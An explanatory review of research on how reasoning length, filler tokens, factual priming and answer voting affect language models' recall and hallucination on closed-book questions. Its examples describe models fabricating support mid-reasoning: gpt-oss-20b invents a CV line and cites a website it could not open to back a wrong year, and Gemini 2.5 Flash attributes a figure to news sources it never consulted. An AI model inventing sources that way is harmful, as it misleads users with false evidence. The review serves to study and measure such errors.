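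On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler helped more as its length increased to about 2,048 tokens. The researchers' summary measure of the pass@k gains rose to that point with small fluctuations, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. They didn't establish why. Thousands of repetitions may be too unlike anything the model saw in training, whereas real reasoning keeps adding new content, so the peak is a poor guide to how long real reasoning should be.

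One of their examples is the question of what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the full-length filler, but not after a single "Let me think." A trace with no relevant facts might therefore help, though a model choosing between neighbouring years could also get the right one by luck.

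Accuracy and pass@k don't show whether filler made the model abstain less. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same model, it answered far more questions with reasoning on and gave many more wrong answers. Filler could have a similar effect, so some of the added correct answers may have come with added errors.

### Why earlier tests of filler found nothing

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with rows of dots and tested it on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The rows ran up to the length of the longest reasoning trace collected for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any set, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) later showed that filler dots could match written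 reasoning on certain tasks, so the earlier failure wasn't a limit of the technology.

Newer models can use filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that adding a sequence of counting numbers as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used questions that combine a recalled fact with a sum, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Adding 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the model using the extra tokens to work on the question.

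As in the Gemini experiment, the gains levelled off and then shrank when the filler was very long. The Mozart questions are weaker evidence about recall, though, because the filler may have helped with the addition. On questions that required recalling two facts and doing a sum, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. Qwen 3 480B didn't improve on the addition questions, so not all large models show the effect.

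### Giving the model only the facts

Traces for simple factual questions rarely contain a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues found that the traces mostly list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for searching. They suspected that related facts make the right answer easier to recall, and called this factual priming. The idea comes from a theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept partly activates related ones.

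To test it, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract every self-contained fact from each trace. They then deleted facts that only repeated the question, as well as statements that identified the correct answer or the answer the model had given. They gave the short list of remaining facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as background information in the prompt with reasoning off, or in place of the trace with reasoning on.

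Each version had a control with meaningless text of the same length. In the prompt version, this filler was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context.", repeated as needed. The lists of facts did considerably better than the filler in both versions, so the extra tokens alone can't explain the gain. The lists recovered most of the pass@k gains of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a list in place of the trace did as well as full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

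In one example, a model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers extracted the list and removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model still answered Birendra when it received the rest of the list with reasoning off, but when it received filler of the same length, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

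This example is unusually favourable because the kings come in a fixed order. The model may find the tenth king by continuing the sequence, much as people recite part of the alphabet to find the letter after Q. Listing earlier winners of the Rosenblatt award could lead a model to Sugeno in the same way, but a question about who wrote an obscure book has no such sequence.

The lists may also give away the answer. The main filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so a list could include several facts about the right author. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version with reasoning off, in which they deleted every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than filler. Some of them may have described the answer without naming it, so a small leak is still possible. Still, this is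 good evidence that related facts help this model recall an answer.

The gains from filler and from facts overlap, because adding a fact gives the model both relevant information and more tokens. The two gains therefore can't be added together to explain the total. The experiments also don't establish that facts matter equally for every model.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained one model to write facts that would help a second, unchanged model answer questions. Both models also received up to ten facts retrieved from documents, none of which contained the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of single-hop questions not used in training.

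| Accuracy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.8% | 50.9% | 19.6% |
| Direct answer with added facts | 31.3% | 59.7% | 21.8% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 33.8% | 60.1% | 22.3% |

The added facts gave nearly the full benefit of ordinary reasoning on TriviaQA and most of it on PopQA, but almost none on Natural Questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, they raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. These results are also less conclusive about priming because the training rewarded the first model when the second answered correctly, so the first model could have learned to include the answer among the facts.

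### Checking the facts in the reasoning

If true facts help a model recall an answer, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues took 100 traces for each question and used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact separately and label it correct, incorrect or undetermined. They discarded traces that contained no facts or contained undetermined ones.

On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one error. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

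Hard questions could produce much of this gap. A model that knows little about an obscure author will probably make mistakes both in its reasoning and in its answer, even if the first mistakes don't cause the second. The checking method may also add to the gap, because the checker was told to mark a fact incorrect if a search found no evidence for it. True facts about obscure subjects would then count as errors more often. The researchers reviewed 20 of the checker's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample.

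Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces that contained errors and ten that didn't, and left out questions the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted the success rate of traces with errors against that of error-free traces, then fitted a line. If errors made no difference, the slope should be about 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which they take as evidence that traces with errors do worse even when difficulty is held constant.

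A slope below 1 can also arise by chance, because a success rate based on a few traces is imprecise, and imprecision in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. If errors had no effect and the questions' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an ordinary regression would have an expected slope of about 0.83 with ten error-free traces per question and about 0.96 with 50. Many questions must have had more than ten, so noise may not explain the whole result, but the slopes are weaker evidence than they look. A better measure would be the average difference in success rates between traces with and without errors for the same question.

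### Selecting traces with correct facts

Another result gives a rough idea of that difference. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how accurate the model would be if it drew its answer only from certain traces among the 100 they already had for each question. They weighted every question equally.

| Accuracy | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Any trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only traces that contain facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
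| Only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Selecting traces with only correct facts raises accuracy by 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA Verified, requiring the trace to contain any facts, correct or not, accounts for 2.3 of those points, and requiring the facts to be correct adds only 1.1. On EntityQuestions, correctness adds 1.4 points.

If about half the traces with facts contained an error, a gain of 1.1 points would imply an average gap of roughly 2 points between traces with and without errors for the same question. The gap across all questions was 15 points, so most of it probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. The same seems true of the 39-point gap on EntityQuestions.

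The gain from selection would also be hard to achieve in ordinary use. It requires several traces and a web search for every fact, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer instead. The researchers also suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training, which is more realistic.

### Whether false facts cause wrong answers

Comparing traces for the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show that false statements in a trace cause wrong answers. A model might select the wrong author at the start, then write false statements about that author's books and give the wrong name. Correcting those statements might not change the answer. Longer traces also have more room for errors, so length could explain part of the link between false statements and wrong answers.

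The paper says that false intermediate facts make a wrong answer more likely. In a June 2026 blog post, Gekhman and colleagues write more cautiously that priming "might be fragile", but also that false intermediate facts "degrade performance". The audit alone can't support that causal claim. To establish cause, researchers have to change a statement in a trace and see whether the answer changes.

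Text in a reasoning trace can affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions for which they included a particular item in more than 99% of their answers. After the researchers inserted hints into the reasoning, that rate fell by 73 to 92 percentage points, though following a hint is different from treating a false claim as true.

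Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, edited the reasoning traces of four Qwen3 models that had been given documents relevant to the questions. When the researchers replaced the right answer in a trace with a wrong one, 40–64% of the previously correct final answers became wrong, even though the models still had the documents. The last line of the trace mattered most. For two of the models, keeping only that line gave almost the same accuracy as keeping the whole trace.

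These models had to answer immediately after the edited trace. Li and colleagues found that models usually followed the documents if they could reason again, but telling them to verify the trace didn't have this effect. A false statement should therefore do the most damage when it comes late or states the conclusion. This experiment doesn't test priming, since Gekhman and colleagues removed statements of the conclusion from their lists.

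Models often recover from a false statement inserted into their reasoning if they can keep reasoning afterwards. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to correct traces from nine models, including inserting invented mathematical statements. One such statement was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives the same result as putting a 5 in front of it and subtracting 10. The model given this statement wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original problem. Most models still reached the correct answer in a majority of eight attempts on nearly every problem. For seven of the nine models, recovering from a false statement made the reasoning only 11–21% longer on average.

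The researchers used only mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine models had already solved. A model can easily test a false rule about multiplication with an example, but if it writes that a book came out in 1987, it can often only check the date against the same uncertain memory. Recovery in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model would recover from a false fact about an award.

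Recovery is much less reliable when the misleading text is longer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started models off with a complete line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the models could continue reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy considerably, but not to the level the models reached when they started from scratch. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in an otherwise correct trace that the model itself had written, which probably explains much of the difference in recovery between the two studies.

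Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested reasoning models on factual questions about the documents that define internet standards. For questions without false premises, 13% of the claims were false in traces that led to false answers, compared with less than 1% in traces that led to correct answers. The researchers then edited the reasoning behind false answers to correct it, but only 22.5% of these cases ended with a correct answer.

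So false claims in the reasoning probably cause some wrong answers, but correcting them usually doesn't fix the answer. The model may repeat the mistake later in the trace, or may never have learned the fact it needs. Inserting a false but related fact into the reasoning for a question the model normally gets right would measure the harm more directly, but none of these experiments does that for closed-book questions.

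## Experiments that make the reasoning longer

Most hybrid models recall more facts with reasoning on, but a model that already reasons might gain little from reasoning for longer. People who keep trying to remember something recall fewer new items with each attempt. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Zhao and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models. They gave 14 reasoning models without search access larger and larger reasoning budgets, and asked them 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES.

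### Three ways to lengthen the reasoning

The method depended on what each model allowed.

| Method | Models | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b | Low, medium, high |
| Effort level | Grok-3 mini | Low, high |
| Token budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens |
| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens |
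| Adding "Wait" | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, three R1-Distill models | 0, 2, 4, 8 or 12 times |

The R1-Distill models are small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a small open-weight model.

Each method can change more than the length of the reasoning. Effort levels are closest to ordinary use, because developers train models to respond to them. But that training may also have changed how models behave at high effort in other ways, such as making them finish with an answer more often.

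Token budgets caused a clearer problem for the Gemini models, which often ran out of tokens before they had finished reasoning. One SimpleQA question is about the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006, which was $3,000. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash had only planned how to look for the figure when its reasoning stopped, and it answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it wrote that CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents all gave $2 million, although it could not consult any of them.

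A tight token budget reduced errors in the other Gemini model but added them in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to guess when its reasoning stopped early. One FRAMES question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model got as far as the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out the date and correctly named Harold Wilson.

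A large budget also didn't make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for very long. In a follow-up test, its average trace grew from about 190 tokens to 290 and then 350 as the budget increased. The Gemini results mostly compare unfinished reasoning with finished reasoning, so they provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning for much longer than necessary.

When a model tries to stop reasoning, the researchers append "Wait" and the model continues. This lengthens the trace, but "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong, so it could make the model doubt its answer regardless of length.

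As in the comparison of reasoning off and on, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were not told to decline when unsure. This matters more for comparisons between models than for changes within each model. Even without that instruction, GPT-5 mini declined about 37% of SimpleQA questions at low effort, so there were many more it could attempt at higher effort.

### Accuracy levels off early

Longer reasoning rarely made the models much more accurate. When o4-mini reasoned more than eight times as long, its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its reasoning nearly tripled in length. On FRAMES, where questions often have several steps, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Both Gemini models gained over six points on SimpleQA as their budgets rose from 256 to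 1,024 tokens, probably because the extra tokens let them finish reasoning. They stopped improving beyond that budget.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not improve consistently. Their standard is strict because it requires accuracy to rise by more than two points from one level to the next, so a model that improves at first and then levels off can fail. A fairer summary is that most of the benefit comes early. Their theoretical explanation is that more computation can't supply information a model never stored.

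The follow-up test used a prompt that didn't tell the models to decline when unsure, so they had less room to gain accuracy just by abstaining less. As reasoning got longer, accuracy stayed almost flat for GPT-5 and o3-mini, fluctuated for Qwen3-8B, and rose and then fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that, under the usual prompt, the models weren't finding many new right answers through longer reasoning and then withholding them. The models made far more errors with the new prompt. Qwen3-8B answered over 90% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered over 70% wrongly.

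### Wrong answers change more than right ones

Errors changed much more than accuracy did. The table shows the changes on SimpleQA for which Zhao and colleagues give figures.

| | How the reasoning grew | Change in hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | More than 8 times as long | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | From 300 to 3,300 tokens | +15 points or more |
| o3-mini | More than 8 times as long | +12 points |
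| GPT-5 | More than 8 times as long | +9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With a larger token budget | +5 points or more |
| Grok-3 mini | From low to high effort | −4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | From 530 to 1,580 tokens | −12 points or more |

With 800 questions, most of these changes are too large to be due to chance. The two smallest are less certain, but Grok-3 mini's error rate also fell by 8 points on FACTS Parametric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by more than 5 points on all three tests. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on SimpleQA Verified, errors rose again for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

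GPT-5 gave nine more wrong answers per hundred questions at high effort than at low effort, which brought its errors nearly back to their level with minimal reasoning. Its F-score stayed near 52% across effort levels, so it must also have given roughly two more right answers per hundred. By this estimate, high effort is better than low effort only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

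### Which answers changed

To find out where the new errors came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions at two reasoning levels. For each question a model got wrong at only one level, they checked whether its response at the other level was correct or an abstention.

When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort on SimpleQA, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two tests, over 85% were. The models that made fewer errors did so mostly by declining more often. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini no longer got wrong at high effort, it declined 93% and answered 7% correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 89% of the questions it no longer got wrong.

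The 95% figure alone doesn't show that abstentions are especially likely to become errors, because a weak model has few right answers to lose. With its usual amount of reasoning, Qwen3-8B got 3.3% of SimpleQA questions right and declined to answer 66.7%. If more reasoning turned a random selection of these right answers and abstentions into errors, about 95% of the new errors would come from abstentions.

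The totals are better evidence, because if errors rise by 25 points while accuracy barely changes, abstentions must fall by about 25 points. The question-by-question comparison adds an estimate of how many right answers the model lost. If 5% of at least 25 new errors per hundred questions replaced right answers, gpt-oss-20b lost a little over one right answer per hundred questions. Some of those losses would probably occur between two runs at the same effort level. Longer reasoning made this model much less reliable, mainly because it guessed more rather than because it lost access to facts it could otherwise recall.

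The two models that declined more often are harder to explain. "Wait" may have made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B doubt its answers, but that would not explain Grok-3 mini, which had only an effort setting. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause of these changes to future work. Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES was an exception to the general pattern. When its budget doubled from 256 to 512 tokens, it correctly answered 71.5% of the questions it no longer got wrong, as one would expect if it had previously had too few tokens to finish.

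### From "maybe in 2005" to an answer

One pair of traces from gpt-oss-20b suggests how more reasoning can lead to a guess. The question is what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. The correct answer is 1993. The model was instructed to answer only if it was sure.

At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and declined.

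At high effort, the model began with 2008 and then tried 2004. It also wrote that the society had named its first fellows in 2001, which must be false if Mylopoulos became one in 1993. After going back and forth between 2005 and 2008, it wrote that the society had recognised him "maybe in 2005". It then wrote a sentence announcing the award in 2005, worded like text recalled from a source, and added that this "might be correct".

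The model then added apparent evidence for 2005. It made up a line on Mylopoulos's CV, "Fellow of AAAI (2005)", and treated it as correct. It briefly mentioned 2003 as a possibility and wrote that it was not entirely sure. It then cited a list on the society's website, which it couldn't open, and wrote that it recalled his name there. It called 2014 unlikely, wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer.

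The instruction to be sure seems to have backfired here. The model kept returning to it and looking for confirmation, but its only source was the same uncertain memory that had produced 2005. The model couldn't open the CV, as a person could have, so it wrote what such a CV might contain, and the invented line became part of the text it used to decide.

### Is it confirmation bias?

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates two places where a belief could act. If Q is the question, R the reasoning, A the answer and B the model's prior belief, then

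P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) · P(A | Q, R, B).

The first factor on the right is the chance that the model writes a particular line of reasoning, and the second is the chance that it gives a particular answer after that reasoning. A biased model might write reasoning that favours the answer it is biased towards, or it might give that answer even when the reasoning is neutral.

The Mylopoulos trace only partly fits the first possibility. The model started with 2008, rather than starting with 2005 and defending it, and at low effort it had leaned towards 2012. It therefore probably had no firm belief about the year beforehand, and seems to have formed one while reasoning. The false starting date of 2001 may have contributed to the error as much as any bias did, since the model never considered a year before 2001 for the award.

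A second trace is stronger evidence because the model came across information that counted against an assumption it had made and failed to use it. A FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer. At high effort, it assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, looked for a game from 2014 and settled on a villain called "The Ark". Late in the trace, it considered that the question might mean *Borderlands 2*, released in 2012, ten years before a 2022 release of *Wonderlands*. That was the right game, and its villain, Handsome Jack, was the right answer, but the model rejected the idea and went back to 2014.

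Two traces can't show how common this is, so Zhao and colleagues measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier and recur more often with more reasoning.

At high effort, the eventual wrong answer appears earlier only relative to the length of the trace. If a low-effort trace has 100 tokens, the answer appears at about token 46. If the high-effort trace is eight times as long, it appears at about token 138, three times as far in. Longer traces also have more room for repetition. Still, at high effort, most of the reasoning comes after the answer has appeared. That later reasoning could be checking the answer or making the model more likely to give it.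 Measuring the same positions for correct answers would help, because if those also appear early and recur often, the pattern is not specific to errors.

*DERELAB* (2026) uses a stricter test. It treats a model's own previous answer as its belief, whether right or wrong, and then supplies new information that supports or undermines it. It measures bias by how much more accurately the model judges the supporting information than the undermining information. A similar test for recall could wait until a model had settled on 2005 and then tell it that the society had fellows before 2001. Without such an experiment, confirmation bias is a plausible description of some traces, but not an established cause of the extra errors. Gekhman and colleagues found that, for the same question, answers are less often right when the reasoning contains invented facts, which is consistent with confirmation bias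 but doesn't show that it causes the errors.

### Many short attempts instead of one long one

Zhao and colleagues also tested adding computation without lengthening the trace. They had five models answer each SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric question independently up to 15 times and took the most common response. Accuracy again changed little. It rose by about four points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, by around one for GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and not at all for o3-mini.

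But errors fell in all five models. The hallucination ratio dropped by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The comparison is clearest for GPT-5 mini, where high effort used about 11 times as many reasoning tokens as low effort and increased errors on SimpleQA by at least 15 points. Generating 15 low-effort answers instead took a similar number of tokens and reduced errors.

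Most of the improvement came from abstention. The table shows what replaced the errors that voting removed on SimpleQA.

| | Abstention | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 3% |

A likely reason is that wrong guesses differ from one another, while abstentions are all the same. Suppose that in 15 attempts to name a year, a model answers "I don't know" six times, "2005" four times, "2008" three times and "2012" twice. A single attempt has a 60% chance of producing a year, but "I don't know" wins the vote. If the model could reliably recall the year, the same year would come up repeatedly and win.

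Voting also keeps one guess from influencing the next, because the model makes each attempt without seeing the others. In a single long trace, the first mention of 2005 stays in the context, and the model can build on it. This may explain the contrast between the two methods, but voting might reduce errors even if building on earlier guesses did no harm.

### Questions about things that don't exist

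A different kind of test seems to contradict the results for gpt-oss-20b. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers with over two trillion tokens. If a model describes one of these as if it were real, it has made up the information.

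When asked what an invented term meant, the two models that the paper classes as reasoning models often supplied a meaning. gpt-oss-20b at low effort did so 55% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model did so 67% of the time. Four of the six models in the main comparison group did so only 9–28% of the time, but Mistral 7B matched gpt-oss-20b, and Gemma 3 12B was worse than either reasoning model, at 87%. These models come from different companies, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning.

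gpt-oss-20b had a lower error rate at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on every type of question. Jung and Gonen suggest that extra tokens may help a model recall what it knows. This does not easily explain the result for invented terms, since the model has nothing to recall about them.

The comparison also has a serious problem, because the model often reached its token limit without answering at medium effort, and the error rates leave those cases out. At high effort, it finished on at most 27% of questions, so few that the paper doesn't report error rates for that setting. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate at medium effort if none or all of the unfinished responses had ended in an error.

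| | Errors, low effort | Errors, medium effort (finished only) | Finished at medium effort | Possible range at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms: does it exist? | 4% | 2% | 98% | 2–4% |
| Terms: meaning | 55% | 41% | 80% | 33–53% |
| Terms: date | 55% | 31% | 51% | 16–65% |
| Terms: place | 73% | 44% | 25% | 11–86% |
| Names: does it exist? | 5% | 4% | 96% | 4–8% |
| Names: meaning | 62% | 58% | 60% | 34–75% |
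| Names: date | 56% | 38% | 48% | 18–70% |
| Names: place | 80% | 68% | 52% | 35–83% |

Medium effort is clearly ahead only on the meaning of invented terms, where it leads by about two points even under the worst-case assumption about the unfinished responses. The other improvements could be real, but they could also appear because the model failed to finish the questions it was most likely to get wrong. This is decent evidence that a moderate increase in reasoning doesn't always cause more invention, and weak evidence that it prevents invention.

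Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't contradict the 25-point rise on SimpleQA. Zhao and colleagues compared low effort with high, while Jung and Gonen compared low with medium. The model's behavior at low effort also differed. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b was told to answer only when sure. It declined many questions at low effort and could start guessing at high effort. The questions about invented terms came without that instruction, and most were worded as if the thing existed. The model was already answering most of those at low effort, so it had less room to get worse.

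The type of question probably matters as well. Mylopoulos and the award are both real, so any recent year looks possible, and a longer search will turn up more years. When a term is invented, a longer search can reveal that nothing about it is familiar. In the Minecraft test, thinking often made models deny that a new item existed. This was wrong because the item was real, but the same tendency gives the right answer when an item is invented.

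### When the facts are in the prompt

*HalluWorld* tests newer models over a wider range of reasoning budgets, but it doesn't test recall. One part has questions about small simulated worlds made of tiles, and another has questions about long logs of command-line sessions. Either the prompt contains the information needed to answer, or the model has to notice that the information is missing. The table gives error rates in percent, and "Highest" is a setting above high effort.

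| | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, simulated worlds | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated worlds | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5, logs | 13.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logs | 20.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.5, logs, uncertainty questions | 19.2 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 15.7 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logs, uncertainty questions | 41.3 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 35.6 |

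In the simulated worlds, the budget made almost no difference overall. The logs run to tens of thousands of characters, and more reasoning usually helped the models find what they needed. GPT-5.5 got most of that benefit at low effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept improving up to the highest setting.

The uncertainty questions are the most relevant to guessing because they test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence. GPT-5.5 did worse on them at three of the four reasoning settings than with no reasoning, and the paper suggests that reasoning interferes with abstention. But there are only about a hundred of these questions, and the difference at each of those three settings is two to four questions. The results for both models look more like noise than a trend. A model can also reread a log to check whether it mentions a file, which gives it firmer grounds for answering "cannot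 determine" than searching its memory for an award does.

### Effort levels on newer models

Results for models from late 2026 suggest that accuracy still levels off. In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an update of the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of its questions right at the highest effort level and 67% at the level below. In April 2026, the firm had reported a similar difference for GPT-5.5, which got 57% right at its highest level and 56% at the next.

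In an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis scored models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the level above. Differences of one point could easily be chance. These comparisons also involve only the top settings, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that errors in OpenAI's models increased greatly between low and high effort.

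## Extra computation on logic problems and on factual questions

Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 24 can work out that the answer is 408 and check it by dividing 408 by 17. Extra time helps with both steps. But nobody can derive the year John Mylopoulos became an AAAI fellow. A person who never learned it can rule out the years before his career began, but further thought won't narrow the rest down to 1993.

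If the same is true of language models, a larger reasoning budget should help more with mathematics than with facts the model never stored. The evidence mostly supports this, though few comparisons isolate recall well. Too much reasoning can also cause errors in mathematics.

### Comparisons across types of task

In an early comparison across many kinds of task, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared answers given with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it.

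The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into planning and execution to see what the reasoning contributed. A model first wrote its plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas. It then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or gave the plan to software to execute. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the improvement. Working through it helped much more, and the software usually did better still. A chain of thought seems to help mainly by letting a model carry out steps and keep track of the results, and a single-hop question has no such steps.

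That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 got twice as many SimpleQA questions right with reasoning on. Sprague and colleagues tested ordinary models that reasoned only when prompted, mostly on multiple-choice or short-answer questions. In WikiProfile, the gains in recall were most consistent in models trained to reason. Multiple-choice tests may also hide some of the benefit, since they supply candidate answers that reasoning might help a model find.

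Newer comparisons include models trained to reason. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) used 151 sets of results on seven benchmarks. They divided the accuracy gain in percentage points by the ratio of new to old token counts, so a five-point gain with five times as many generated tokens scores 1. The highest average score was on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students. Scores were low on two tests that the researchers class as knowledge recall, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions).

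The label "knowledge recall" is doubtful for both tests. MMLU-Pro includes mathematics, and Sprague and colleagues found that most of the gain from reasoning on it came from questions with an equals sign. On GPQA, *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy from 37.0% to 55.8%. A large gain can still score poorly if it takes many tokens, so Wani and colleagues show that reasoning uses many tokens to improve results on these tests, but not that it fails to help recall.

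Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 11 models at several thinking levels on new problems written by experts. In several model families, estimated ability was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 logits higher at the highest level than at the lowest, enough to raise a score of 50% on a typical problem to about 65–71%. The gains shrank as the models used more thinking tokens. A model's ability in any one category was usually close to its overall ability, probably because most of the problems require several kinds of reasoning at once. Patel and colleagues avoided problems that depend on obscure facts, so their results are weak evidence about recall.

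### When medical knowledge is missing

Medical exams test both recall and reasoning, since a doctor has to know what a symptom can mean before weighing possible diagnoses. Most questions, though, mainly test recall. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a trained classifier to sort the questions in common medical benchmarks and estimated that only 32.8% depend mainly on reasoning.

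In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on medical reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then varied how many tokens the models could use to reason. Accuracy improved up to about 4,000 tokens and then levelled off. Adding "Wait" to force the models to keep reasoning brought little improvement, but those tests had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so they don't show what much longer forced reasoning would do.

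The researchers blame missing knowledge. One of their example questions depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The smallest and least trained of the three models lacked this fact and answered wrongly, even though it wrote the longest reasoning. The other two had learned it and needed only brief reasoning.

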